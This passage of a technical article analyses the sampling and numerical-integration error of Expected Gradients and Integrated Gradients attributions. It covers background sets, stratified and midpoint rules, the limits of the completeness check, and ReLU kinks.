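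Someone who wants the Shapley value can sample it directly by drawing a random order along with each baseline and switching the features one at a time. For feature 1, each draw has a variance of 0.089, which is higher than EG's, but its mean is the Shapley value. After about 39 draws, the average has a smaller typical distance from the Shapley value than EG does. However, each draw takes $d + 1$ model evaluations, while an EG draw takes one gradient.

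### A finite background set

In practice, $D$ is a finite set of rows, called the background set, often sampled from the training data. If the user defines $D$ as exactly those rows, every formula above applies to the average of IG over them. If the rows stand in for a larger population, they introduce a separate sampling error.

Suppose the set contains $M$ independent draws from the population, and the estimator picks $N$ rows from it with replacement. Relative to the population EG value, the variance is

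$$\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\alpha^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{M}\left(1 - \frac1N\right).$$

The second part doesn't vanish as $N$ grows. For feature 1 of $x_1x_2^2$ and a background set of 100 rows, 10,000 draws give a standard error of about 0.002 around the EG value of that set, but 0.021 around the population value. An interval computed from the draws alone would be about nine times too narrow for the population value.

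Sampling without replacement uses the set better. If each row appears at most once, the baseline part of the variance relative to the set is

$$\frac{v_b}{N}\cdot\frac{M-N}{M-1},$$

where $v_b$ is the variance of IG across the $M$ rows. It falls to zero at $N = M$, leaving only the noise from the positions. With 100 rows used once each, the variance relative to the population is 0.00059, the same as for 100 fresh draws. Picking 100 times with replacement from the same set gives 0.0010, because some rows appear repeatedly and others not at all.

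*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) examines the same issue for SHAP on one data set and one deep-learning model. It attributes the greater stability of explanations with larger background sets to the usual convergence at the square root of the sample size, and recommends using as large a set as possible, even the whole training set. The obstacle it describes is that SHAP's computation grows in proportion to the number of background rows. The EG estimator largely avoids this problem because its computation depends on the number of draws. Drawing 200 times from a million rows takes as many gradients as drawing 200 times from a hundred, so there is little reason to reduce the set first.

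The choice of rows also affects what an attribution means. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that different background distributions define different games, and hence different Shapley values, for the same model and input. Resampling the background can therefore change an explanation. The same holds for EG, so two analysts with different background sets may get different attributions even if both their estimates have converged.

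Independent sampling leaves random clumps and gaps, so a more careful selection can represent the data with fewer rows. Kernel thinning, an algorithm from statistics, looks for a subset with a small maximum mean discrepancy from the full data, meaning that averages over the two are close for a class of smooth functions. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) apply kernel thinning to several explanation methods, including EG, in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*. They reduce $n$ rows to about $\sqrt n$ and report that thinning often matches the error of random sampling with a half to a third as many rows.

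Their bound for single explanations applies to averages of model outputs, which Shapley methods use. EG instead averages $\mathrm{IG}_i(x,b)$ over $b$, so thinning should help to the extent that this function varies smoothly with $b$. Thinning doesn't reduce the error from sampling positions along the path. With a thinned set, the error from baselines may already be small, in which case it makes sense to use several positions per baseline, unlike with independent draws.

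### One draw per example in training

Erion and colleagues train a model with a penalty on its EG attributions. They use one draw per example, which adds one gradient call to each training step. They take the baselines from the batch already in memory. Shifting the batch by one place pairs each example with another as its baseline, and $k$ shifts give $k$ baselines per example. Over a full pass through the data, every training example serves as a baseline.

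The errors from single draws largely cancel over many training steps, as long as each step has the right direction on average. Erion and colleagues use 100 draws for the attribution maps they display after training.

Cancellation is a complete explanation for the success of single draws only if the penalty is linear in the attributions. For a squared attribution, an estimate from $k$ independent draws satisfies

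$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{EG}}_i^2\big] = \mathrm{EG}_i^2 + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{k}.$$

A squared penalty computed from few draws penalises variation between baselines and path points as well as the size of the attribution. For feature 1 of $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, the square of the exact value is 0.093, but the mean square of a single draw is 0.152. Averaging ten draws lowers this to 0.099. Multiplying two independent estimates instead of squaring one removes the excess, because the mean of their product is $\mathrm{EG}_i^2$.

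For their image models, Erion and colleagues penalise the absolute difference between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. This penalty is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average over single draws is at least as large as its value for the exact attributions. Training that makes the average one-draw penalty small therefore makes the exact penalty small. The inequality is only a guide to their experiments, because they divide each attribution map by its standard deviation before applying the penalty.

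It doesn't cover the paper's other penalties, which act on the average absolute attribution of each feature and aren't convex in the individual attributions. For these, Erion and colleagues used 10 draws in a drug-response model and 100 in a mortality model trained on just 100 patients.

### Averaging attributions over bins of a feature's value

Attributions for many inputs can also show how a feature's contribution changes with its value. For example, an analyst can compute the attribution of blood pressure for $n$ patients, divide the range of blood pressure into bins and average the attributions in each. The bins group explained inputs, so their width affects the resulting curve but not any patient's attribution.

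The curve estimates the mean attribution among inputs with a given value of the feature. Wide bins blur it, because one average has to represent a range over which the curve rises or falls. Narrow bins contain few inputs, so their averages are noisy. Suppose the feature is uniform on $[0,1]$, the curve has slope $c$, and attributions at the same feature value have variance $\tau^2$. For bins of width $w$, each with about $nw$ inputs, the mean squared error is approximately

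$$\mathrm{MSE}(w) = \frac{c^2w^2}{12} + \frac{\tau^2}{nw}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w^* = \left(\frac{6\tau^2}{n c^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \mathrm{MSE}(w^*) = \frac{c^2 (w^*)^2}{4}.$$

The best bin width shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$ and the squared error as $n^{-2/3}$, the standard rate for a piecewise-constant average. With eight times as many inputs, the best bins are half as wide and the squared error falls to a quarter.

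If the attributions are estimates from $N$ draws, sampling noise adds $\sigma^2/N$ to $\tau^2$. For $x_1x_2^2$ with both inputs and baselines uniform on the unit square, the curve for feature 1 is the straight line $\tfrac{11}{36}(x_1 - \tfrac12)$. Averaged over the inputs, exact attributions have $\tau^2 = 0.0018$, and using a single draw adds 0.0158. For $n = 1{,}000$, the best number of bins is about 21 with exact attributions and about 10 with one draw per input.

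When more inputs are available, it is still better to use many inputs with one draw each than few inputs with many draws. With a fixed budget of $nN$ gradients, the variance in a bin is proportional to $(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/N)/n$, or $(N\tau^2 + \sigma^2)/(nN)$, which is smallest at $N = 1$. The individual attributions don't have to be accurate, because a curve uses only their averages.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, build such curves from SHAP values and from LIME, a method that fits a simple model around each input. They add up the curves of all features and measure how well the sum reproduces the original model's predictions on new data. They use 20 bins with edges at quantiles, so each bin holds about the same number of inputs, and at least ten. They didn't test other bin counts, which they name as a limitation.

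They also join the bin averages with straight lines instead of using a step function. For a curve with two continuous derivatives, this reduces the bias in the interior of the range to order $w^2$, so the squared error there can fall as $n^{-4/5}$ with a suitable width. A fixed 20 bins can't achieve either rate, because adding inputs doesn't remove the bias.

When features are dependent, a binned curve also reflects features other than the one on its axis. For example, patients with high blood pressure tend to be older, so if blood pressure interacts with age in the model, the average in each bin depends on the ages of the patients in it.

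### What a sampling interval leaves out

The intervals so far treat the fitted model as fixed. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, explicitly do the same for their own importance measure. They set aside the uncertainty from training and argue that if a poor model leads to misleading scores, the fault lies with the model. That is reasonable when the question is how a particular deployed model reached its output.

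Eliminating sampling error isn't enough when the attribution is supposed to describe the world. Suppose a linear regression estimates a coefficient of 2 with a standard error of 0.5, and the input exceeds the mean baseline by 3 on that feature. The EG value is 6. Using every baseline makes the sampling error zero, because the slope is constant, but the uncertainty in the coefficient alone gives a 95 per cent interval of about $6 \pm 2.9$ for the corresponding value in the true relationship.

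Noise in individual attributions also inflates the mean absolute and mean squared attributions that people often use to rank features over many inputs. In the uniform example, the exact mean square for feature 1 over all inputs is 0.0096. With five draws per input, the expected value is 0.0127, about a third too high, and adding more inputs doesn't correct it. The product of two independent estimates removes this excess too, but not the error from the fitted model.

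Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, address the fitted model's error for such summaries. They aim to estimate the random-baseline Shapley value of the true regression function (the mean outcome for people with given features). They show that inserting a fitted model and averaging gives valid confidence intervals only if the model's error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. Even a correctly specified linear regression doesn't meet this condition.

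Their remedy is a correction, and a mean square shows how it works. Let $\hat\phi$ be an estimate of a SHAP value $\phi$. The error of $\hat\phi^2$ is roughly proportional to $\hat\phi - \phi$. Adding $2\hat\phi(\phi - \hat\phi)$ gives

$$\hat\phi^2 + 2\hat\phi(\phi - \hat\phi) = \phi^2 - (\hat\phi - \phi)^2,$$

so only the squared error remains, and this can be negligible compared with $1/\sqrt n$ even when the error itself is not. The true $\phi$ is unknown, but the average contribution over random baselines can take its place. A second correction uses the differences between observed outcomes and the model's predictions to remove the leading error of the regression. Whitehouse and colleagues combine these corrections over pairs of observations, one as the explained input and the other as the baseline, and prove that the resulting estimate is approximately normal in large samples.

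The mean absolute SHAP value is harder because the absolute value has a corner at zero. For this and other powers below 2, the estimator replaces the power with a smooth function based on the hyperbolic tangent and reduces the smoothing at a controlled rate as the sample grows.

The intervals require that outcomes are bounded and that combining some features of one person with the remaining features of another produces inputs that could occur in the population. Age and years of employment can violate the second condition, since a combined record might describe a 20-year-old with 30 years of work. The results apply to SHAP, not to EG. The EG version of the target would depend on derivatives of the unknown regression function, which are generally harder to estimate than the function itself.

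## Dividing the path into bins: numerical integration and stratified sampling

With independent draws, halving the error of an EG estimate takes four times as many gradients. Part of that error comes from the random positions $\alpha$, and spreading the positions evenly reduces this part much faster. In the simplest case, with a single fixed baseline $b$, the term $T_i$ (the feature's change times its partial derivative) depends only on $\alpha$, and integrating $T_i$ over $\alpha$ gives $\mathrm{IG}_i(x,b)$.

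A numerical rule divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $k$ bins of width $h = 1/k$ and evaluates $T_i$ at one or more positions in each bin. Its error depends on where those positions are and on how smooth $T_i$ is.

### Left, right and midpoint sums

The right sum uses the right end of every bin, $h\sum_{j=1}^k T_i(jh)$, and the left sum uses the left end. Suppose that the gradient of $f$ is Lipschitz along the path with constant $L$, meaning that between any two points on the line it changes by at most $L$ times their distance. Then $T_i$ changes by at most $L_i|\alpha - \alpha'|$ between positions $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$, where

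$$L_i = |x_i - b_i|\,\|x-b\|\,L.$$

At a distance $s$ from the right end of a bin, $T_i$ therefore differs from the value that the sum uses by at most $L_i s$. The error in one bin is at most $\int_0^h L_i s\,ds = L_i h^2/2$, and adding up the $k = 1/h$ bins gives

$$|\text{right sum} - \mathrm{IG}_i| \le \frac{L_i h}{2}.$$

The left sum has the same bound. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) gives the version of this bound for the sum over all features, $L\|x-b\|^2/(2k)$, for each straight segment of the paths it uses.

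If $T_i$ is continuously differentiable, the leading error of the right sum is $\tfrac h2\,[T_i(1) - T_i(0)]$. The left sum has the same leading error with the opposite sign, so averaging the two sums cancels it.

The midpoint rule gets the same improvement from $k$ evaluations. Let $f$ have three continuous derivatives, so that $T_i$ has two. In a bin with midpoint $m$,

$$T_i(\alpha) = T_i(m) + T_i'(m)(\alpha - m) + \tfrac12 T_i''(\xi)(\alpha-m)^2$$

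for some $\xi$ in the bin. The linear part integrates to zero, because it is as far above $T_i(m)$ on one side as below it on the other. The integral of $(\alpha - m)^2$ over the bin is $h^3/12$. Summing over the bins gives

$$|\text{midpoint sum} - \mathrm{IG}_i| \le \frac{h^2}{24}\,\max_\alpha |T_i''(\alpha)|.$$

For $f(x) = x_1x_2^2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the integrand for feature 1 is $\alpha^2$, so the feature's attribution is $1/3$. With $k = 10$ bins, the right sum is $(1 + 4 + \dots + 100)/1000 = 0.385$, an error of about 0.052. The midpoint sum is 0.3325, an error of about 0.0008. Doubling the number of bins roughly halves the right sum's error and quarters the midpoint sum's error.

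On a straight line, the midpoint rule takes no more computation than the left or right sum. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) uses the left sum on paths that a generative model produces. It notes that both rules take one gradient per bin, but the midpoint rule also requires the states between the stored ones. IG can compute those states directly because its path is a known line, so there is little reason to prefer a left or right sum for a smooth model.

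*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) measures the midpoint rule's convergence rate on real data. It applies IG to a measure of topic activity on the social network Bluesky, with users as the features. The exact attributions for this output have a formula, so the error is known. For 10,000 users, the relative error is 0.0040 with 5 points, 0.0010 with 10, 0.00025 with 20 and 0.00001 with 100, so it falls in proportion to $1/k^2$. The paper states this rate for outputs with bounded second derivatives, but that condition is too weak. The integrand is already a first derivative of $f$, so bounding $T_i''$ requires a bound on the third derivatives of $f$. If only the second derivatives are bounded, the midpoint rule's error bound is $L_ih/4$, which is half the bound for the right sum but of the same order.

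### Gauss–Legendre points for very smooth models

A Gauss–Legendre rule sets both the positions and the weights of its $m$ points so that it integrates every polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly. For example, two equally weighted points at $\alpha \approx 0.211$ and $0.789$ give exactly $1/3$ for the integral of $\alpha^2$ from 0 to 1.

If $T_i$ is analytic, meaning that around every position it equals a convergent power series, the error of an $m$-point Gauss–Legendre rule falls geometrically, at least as fast as a constant times $\rho^{-2m}$ for some $\rho > 1$. In the earlier logistic regression with log-odds $-2 + 3x_1 + x_2$, IG attributes a probability increase of 0.571 to feature 1. Gauss–Legendre rules with two, three and four points miss this value by 0.025, 0.003 and 0.0003. The midpoint rule needs about 16 points to match the accuracy of the four-point rule.

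Most networks are not polynomials, but they can be designed to be. *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ReLU activations of a graph neural network with $z + \theta z^2$, where the network learns $\theta$, and replaces normalisation with fixed scaling factors that the network also learns. Each block at most doubles the degree, so after $B$ blocks the output has degree at most $2^B$ in the inputs. Its partial derivatives have degree at most $2^B - 1$, so $2^{B-1}$ Gauss–Legendre points integrate them exactly. With four blocks and eight points, the measured error falls to the level of single-precision rounding.

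The restriction lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on four of five data sets and raised it on the fifth. The guarantee covers the network's raw class score, not the probability, because softmax, which produces the probabilities, isn't a polynomial. The practical gain is in computation. When Feng, Yang and colleagues applied ordinary numerical IG to the same networks, it did almost equally well in tests that remove or keep the highest-ranked nodes, so its integration error had little effect on those tests.

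### One random point in each bin

Stratified sampling draws one position $\alpha_j$ uniformly at random from each bin and averages the $k$ values $T_i(\alpha_j)$. The expected value of $T_i(\alpha_j)$ is the average of $T_i$ over bin $j$, and averaging these over all the bins gives the whole integral. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any $k$, unlike the sums above.

For its variance, note that within a narrow bin $T_i$ is close to a straight line with slope $T_i'(m_j)$, where $m_j$ is the midpoint of bin $j$, and a uniform position in the bin has variance $h^2/12$. The term from bin $j$ then has variance of about $T_i'(m_j)^2h^2/12$. The draws are independent, so

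$$\operatorname{Var} \approx \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{j=1}^k \frac{T_i'(m_j)^2}{12k^2} \approx \frac{1}{12k^3}\int_0^1 T_i'(\alpha)^2\,d\alpha.$$

The standard error is of order $k^{-3/2}$, compared with $k^{-1/2}$ for plain sampling, if the gradient is Lipschitz. It is then at most $L_i/\sqrt{12k^3}$.

For $\alpha^2$, the variance is $4/(45k)$ with plain sampling and $\big(\tfrac19 - \tfrac{1}{45k^2}\big)/k^3$ with stratified sampling. At $k = 10$, stratifying lowers the standard error from 0.094 to 0.0105.

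| Points $k$ | Right sum, error | Midpoint, error | Plain sampling, standard error | Stratified, standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.052 | 0.00083 | 0.094 | 0.0105 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0000083 | 0.030 | 0.00033 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.000000083 | 0.0094 | 0.000011 |

With equal bins and one draw in each, stratifying can't increase the variance, even for an integrand that isn't smooth. The variance of a plain draw is the average variance within the bins plus the variance between the bin averages, and stratifying removes the second part. *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026) states this result and applies it to the random time steps of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

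The midpoint rule is more accurate than stratified sampling in every row of the table, but its error is a bias. If EG uses the same few midpoints on every baseline's line, the biases can all have the same sign, and averaging over more baselines doesn't remove them. Stratified sampling avoids this problem because its errors have mean zero and average out.

Stratified sampling can be made more accurate by pairing each random position in a bin with its mirror image about the bin's midpoint and evaluating the gradient at both. The linear part of $T_i$ cancels within each pair, so the standard error is of order $k^{-5/2}$ if the integrand has two continuous derivatives. For $\alpha^2$, five bins with one pair each take ten gradient evaluations and have a standard error of 0.0013, about an eighth of the error for ten bins with one draw each.

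Drawing points at random from a fine grid has no such benefit. *IGU-LoRA* (2026) scores a model's weights with an IG-style integral. It starts from the trapezoid rule on a grid but evaluates only a random sample of the interior grid points. Its proof splits the error into a discretisation part, which depends on the grid, and a sampling part. If the sampled points are independent, the sampling part falls only as one over the square root of their number. For $\alpha^2$, ten such points give a standard error of about 0.09 however fine the grid is.

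### Spreading the bins over many baselines

The EG estimator samples only one position on each line, but one can stratify the positions across its $N$ draws by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into $N$ bins and giving draw $j$ a fresh baseline and a random position in bin $j$. In expectation, each draw contributes the average of $T_i$ over its bin and over $D$, so the estimate stays unbiased for EG. Stratifying requires no extra gradients.

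Let $\mu(\alpha)$ be the mean of $T_i$ over baselines at a fixed position. The variance of one plain draw splits as

$$\operatorname{Var}(T_i) = \operatorname{Var}_\alpha[\mu(\alpha)] + \mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[\operatorname{Var}_b(T_i \mid \alpha)\big].$$

Stratifying removes nearly all of the first part. The second part remains and still falls as $1/N$, so the overall rate is unchanged.

For feature 1 of $x_1x_2^2$ with input $(1,1)$ and uniform baselines, the first part of the variance is 0.0094 out of a total of 0.0589. With 100 draws, stratifying lowers the standard error only from 0.0243 to 0.0222. In the saturating example with input 2 and baselines 0 and 1, the first part is a third of the variance.

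The gain is larger when the target is the EG value of a fixed background set. If each of the set's $N$ rows is used once and the $N$ bins are assigned to the rows in random order, neither the differences between baselines nor the average trend along $\alpha$ contributes to the sampling error. The remaining error comes from the interaction between the two, which is the extent to which the shape of $T_i$ along the line depends on the baseline. For 100 rows in the same example, the standard error around the set's own EG value is about 0.0076, compared with 0.0123 if the positions are independent.

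For one unusual choice of $D$, EG needs no random sampling at all. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, place the baselines at random on the line from $b$ to $x$. IG from the baseline at position $s$ is the integral of $T_i$ from $s$ to 1. If $s$ is uniform, a position $\alpha$ counts whenever $s < \alpha$, which has probability $\alpha$, and so

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \alpha\,T_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

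Kamalov and colleagues evaluate this with a right Riemann sum of $m$ terms and contrast its error of order $1/m$ with the $1/\sqrt m$ of random baselines. In their test on a sigmoid function of three features, the sum's error was orders of magnitude smaller for the same number of gradients. A midpoint sum would reduce the error to order $1/m^2$ for a model with three continuous derivatives. EG's usual estimator takes one gradient per baseline, although they describe the random version as requiring a full path integral for each. When the baselines come from a data set, EG generally can't be reduced to a single integral in this way.

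### Jumps in the gradient

The rates above assume that $T_i$ is at least continuous. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps wherever the line crosses from one linear region to another, and $T_i$ is constant in between.

Suppose that $T_i$ has one jump of size $J$ and is Lipschitz on either side. The jump falls inside one bin, and let $p$ be the fraction of that bin before the jump. The draw from this bin lands before the jump with probability $p$ and after it otherwise, so its variance is about $p(1-p)J^2$, however narrow the bin is. The other bins together contribute variance of order $1/k^3$ to the average, but this one contributes

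$$\frac{p(1-p)J^2}{k^2} \le \frac{J^2}{4k^2}.$$

The standard error is therefore of order $1/k$, and at most about $J/(2k)$ for large $k$. It shrinks more slowly than $k^{-3/2}$ but faster than with plain sampling. If $n$ jumps of this size fall in separate bins, their variances add and the bound becomes $\sqrt n\,J/(2k)$.

The midpoint rule uses the value from one side of the jump for the whole bin, which causes an error of up to $J/(2k)$, so its error is of order $1/k$ instead of $1/k^2$. The right sum's error is of order $1/k$ with or without the jump.

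For the saturating function $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ with baseline 0 and input 3, $T(\alpha)$ is 3 up to $\alpha = 1/3$ and 0 afterwards, so the attribution is 1.

| Points $k$ | Midpoint, error | Plain sampling, standard error | Stratified, standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.447 | 0.141 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.141 | 0.014 |

With $k = 9$, the jump would be on the boundary between two bins, and the midpoint and stratified estimates would both be exact. For functions with jumps, a slightly larger $k$ can therefore increase the error.

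### The completeness check and its blind spot

Without a formula for the exact attributions, users usually judge whether $k$ is large enough from the completeness residual, which for a single baseline is measured relative to $f(x) - f(b)$. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, recall the original IG paper's advice to add steps if the residual exceeds 5 per cent of the change in output.

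Feng, Yang and colleagues prove that the completeness error in this check equals the numerical integration error for the integral of $u'(\alpha)$, the derivative of the output along the line. As in the proof of completeness, the terms of all features sum to $u'(\alpha)$, so adding the right Riemann sums for the individual features gives the right Riemann sum for $u'$. They state the proof for the right Riemann sum, but it works for any rule that uses the same positions and weights for every feature.

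For $x_1x_2^2$, the summed term is $3\alpha^2$. With ten bins, the right sum gives a total of 1.155 instead of 1, so it correctly fails the 5 per cent test. The right sum needs at least 31 bins to pass, while the midpoint rule needs only three.

The theorem covers only the sum. Errors that cancel between features escape the check, with fixed positions as with random ones. Consider

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + (x_1 - x_2)\,x_1^2,$$

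with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Along the diagonal, the terms are $T_1 = 1 + \alpha^2$ and $T_2 = 1 - \alpha^2$, so the true attributions are $4/3$ and $2/3$. One right-endpoint step evaluates the gradient only at $\alpha = 1$ and gives $(2, 0)$. These sum to 2, which is exactly the change in output, so the check reports no error at all. Yet one attribution is 50 per cent too high and the other has disappeared. A single left-endpoint step gives $(1, 1)$ and also passes. Since $T_1 + T_2 = 2$ at every position, any set of positions passes as long as the weights sum to 1.

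Feng, Yang and colleagues conclude that the completeness error can stand in for the integration error. A large completeness error does prove that some attributions are wrong, because the sum of the features' absolute errors is at least as large, but attributions can still be wrong when the completeness error is small. Swain and Singhi make the same point when they call their completeness-based measure a lower bound on the true error.

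A second check, which catches most of the errors the first one misses, is to double $k$ and see how much each attribution changes. In the example, going from one right-endpoint step to two changes the attributions from $(2, 0)$ to $(1.625, 0.375)$, which shows that the first estimate was inaccurate. For a smooth model, the change also estimates the remaining error, which is about as large as the last change with the right-endpoint sum and about a third of it with the midpoint rule. For $\alpha^2$, going from 10 to 20 midpoints changes the estimate by 0.00063 and leaves an error of 0.00021. Jumps make these error estimates unreliable, and two values of $k$ can agree by accident.

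Some recent work uses both kinds of check. *Compact but Moving* (2026) integrates the response of a world model, a network that predicts how its environment will change. Measured on a vector of 64 outputs, the median endpoint error must be below 1 per cent and the median change between 16 and 32 subintervals below 0.5 per cent. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides a change in output among 16,384 routes through a network. It compares each route's contribution with its value at 512 steps and reports the completeness error separately. At eight steps, the completeness error was already below 1 per cent of the change in output, so it alone would have been little help in choosing a step count.

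The check is also uninformative for methods that force the attributions to add up. *IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) divides the change in output over each step among the features in proportion to their squared partial derivatives. The total is then exact for any number of steps, but the method converges to something other than IG. For $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$, with both features moving from 0 to 1, IG gives 3 and 1, while IDGI gives 3.6 and 0.4 regardless of the number of steps.

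### Uneven bins

Bins of equal width waste gradient evaluations where $T_i$ hardly changes, so the widths can vary along the line. Niwarthana and colleagues point out that this affects only the error from finite steps. Each evaluation must be weighted by the width of its bin, because an equally weighted average of unevenly spaced terms would converge to a different value.

RiemannOpt, the method of Swain and Singhi, chooses the positions for a left sum. With positions $\alpha_0 < \alpha_1 < \dots < \alpha_n$ that run from one end of the line to the other, a first-order Taylor expansion in each bin gives the approximate error bound

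$$\frac12\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} |T_i'(\alpha_j)|\,(\alpha_{j+1} - \alpha_j)^2.$$

The method then works in four steps:

1. Take 200 correctly classified images and compute the gradients at 128 equally spaced positions on each line.
2. Estimate $|T_i'|$ from the differences between neighbouring positions, and average it over all pixels and images.
3. Interpolate this average to get one curve over $\alpha$.
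4. Find the positions that minimise the bound for this curve, using Powell's method, a search that needs no derivatives.

The positions then serve for every other image that the same model classifies, so the preparation happens only once.

A short calculation shows what the best positions look like. Write $g$ for the average of $|T_i'|$, and let $r(\alpha)$ be the number of positions per unit length, so that the bin width is about $1/r(\alpha)$. The bound becomes $\tfrac12\int g/r\,d\alpha$, and for a fixed number of bins $k$ it is smallest when $r$ is proportional to $\sqrt g$. The smallest value, next to the bound for equal bins, is

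$$\frac{1}{2k}\left(\int_0^1 \sqrt{g}\,d\alpha\right)^2 \le \frac{1}{2k}\int_0^1 g\,d\alpha.$$

Uneven bins therefore reduce the constant in the bound but don't change its order. For $T = \alpha^2$, the bound falls by only a ninth. If all the change in $T$ happens in one tenth of the line, the bound falls by a factor of ten.

Image models are closer to the second case. For InceptionV3, an image classifier, Swain and Singhi found that the gradients change fastest near $\alpha = 0.1$, where the image first becomes bright enough for the model to recognise. They report these relative completeness errors for IG:

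| Positions | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally spaced | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| RiemannOpt | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |

The advantage of uneven bins is large at 16 positions and gone at 128, possibly because the bound adds up absolute errors. With equal bins, errors where $T_i$ rises cancel errors where it falls, which leaves only the difference between the two ends of the line. Uneven bins disturb this cancellation. The comparison doesn't include the midpoint rule, which might have helped as much without any preparation. The completeness error can also miss errors in individual pixels.

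An earlier method, *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023), adapts the bins to each image by giving more steps to the intervals where the class probability changes most. It reaches the same convergence threshold 2.6 to 3.6 times as fast as equal steps. But the change in probability is a sum over all features, so this rule, like the completeness check, can miss effects that cancel across features. For the earlier function $A\,x_1x_2(x_2 - x_1)$, the output stays at zero along the diagonal while both features' terms keep changing, so a rule based on the output would not add steps anywhere.

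The number of steps can also vary between baselines. *XU-RS* (2026) explains the uncertainty of a language model by averaging IG over 128 baselines. It uses 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, which takes 73,216 gradient evaluations, not counting earlier runs and checks. Using 2,048 points for every baseline would have taken 262,144. *XU-RS* did not run that larger calculation, so the accuracy of the smaller one relative to it is unknown.

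Fully adaptive integration chooses where to add points while it runs. *Neural Network Path Optimization for Finding Transition States* (2026), a chemistry paper, uses it for integrals along reaction paths. In each bin, the algorithm computes the integral with two rules of different order that share evaluation points, and uses their difference to estimate the error. It halves every bin whose estimated error exceeds the tolerance and tries again, up to a set number of splits. When the integral is a vector, the test uses the size of the whole error vector. If this test were applied to IG with one component per feature, errors of opposite sign would not cancel, as they can in the completeness check.

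Adaptive halving also works well for an isolated jump. Only the bin containing the jump keeps failing the error test, and each split halves that bin's width, so the error from the jump falls geometrically while each split adds a fixed number of gradients. The advantage shrinks when a line crosses thousands of kinks, because the algorithm has to narrow the bins around each large kink separately.

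## Models that are not smooth: kinks, steep steps and discrete inputs

When the line from $b$ to $x$ crosses a kink at a single point, numerical integration converges more slowly, but the IG value is still well defined. Other kinds of non-smoothness are more serious. If the line runs along a kink, the partial derivatives may not exist anywhere on it. Most draws miss a very steep rise in the output, and all of them miss a jump.

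### Where the IG integral exists

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn work with two classes of models. The first is the real analytic functions, such as polynomials and networks with sigmoid or softplus activations. IG exists for all of them because their gradients are continuous. The second is feed-forward networks that combine analytic layers with ReLUs. This class covers most common architectures. It includes networks that take maxima, because $\max(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$.

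*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that the kinks of such a network have zero volume in the box between $b$ and $x$. This doesn't guarantee that IG exists, because the line from $b$ to $x$ also has zero volume and could lie entirely on a kink. IG exists if the partial derivatives exist at almost every position $\alpha$, meaning that the exceptions have total length zero.

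If the line meets the kinks only in a set of length zero, smoothing the network slightly changes IG only slightly. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace every ReLU with the softplus function $\ln(1 + e^{cz})/c$, which approaches the ReLU as $c$ grows. They prove that, under this condition, the IG attributions of the smoothed network converge to those of the original.

### A line that runs along a kink

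Their example of a failure is $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The two features are equal at every point on the line from the baseline to the input, so the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on it and IG is undefined.

Software still returns attributions here because neural-network libraries compute gradients by backpropagation, which uses some value $s$ for the slope of the ReLU at zero, as *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) explains. If the program computes the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$, the gradient it returns on the line is $(s, 1-s)$, and these are also the attributions. With $s = 0$, feature 2 gets the whole attribution, but feature 1 gets it if the program computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$ instead. Replacing the ReLU with softplus gives each feature $1/2$, as baseline Shapley does.

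The same paper shows how arbitrary the result can be. The expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(-t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t) + t$ is zero for every $t$, but with $s = 0$, backpropagation gives it a slope of 1 at $t = 0$. Adding 100 times this expression to the first program, with $t = x_1 - x_2$, leaves the function unchanged but changes the attributions from $(0, 1)$ to $(100, -99)$. IG normally gives the same result for two programs that compute the same function, but it may not when the path runs along a kink.

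All these pairs sum to 1, the change in output, so the completeness check can't detect the problem. The sums are correct because the model keeps a chain rule even at its kinks. *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019) studies functions with this property. At almost every position on a path, any allowed substitute for the gradient gives the correct rate of change of the output along the path. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) proves that every continuous piecewise-smooth function has this property, and *Tame Riemannian Stochastic Approximation* (2023) includes the result that backpropagation returns such a substitute. The proof of completeness therefore still works on a kink, but it fixes only the sum of the attributions.

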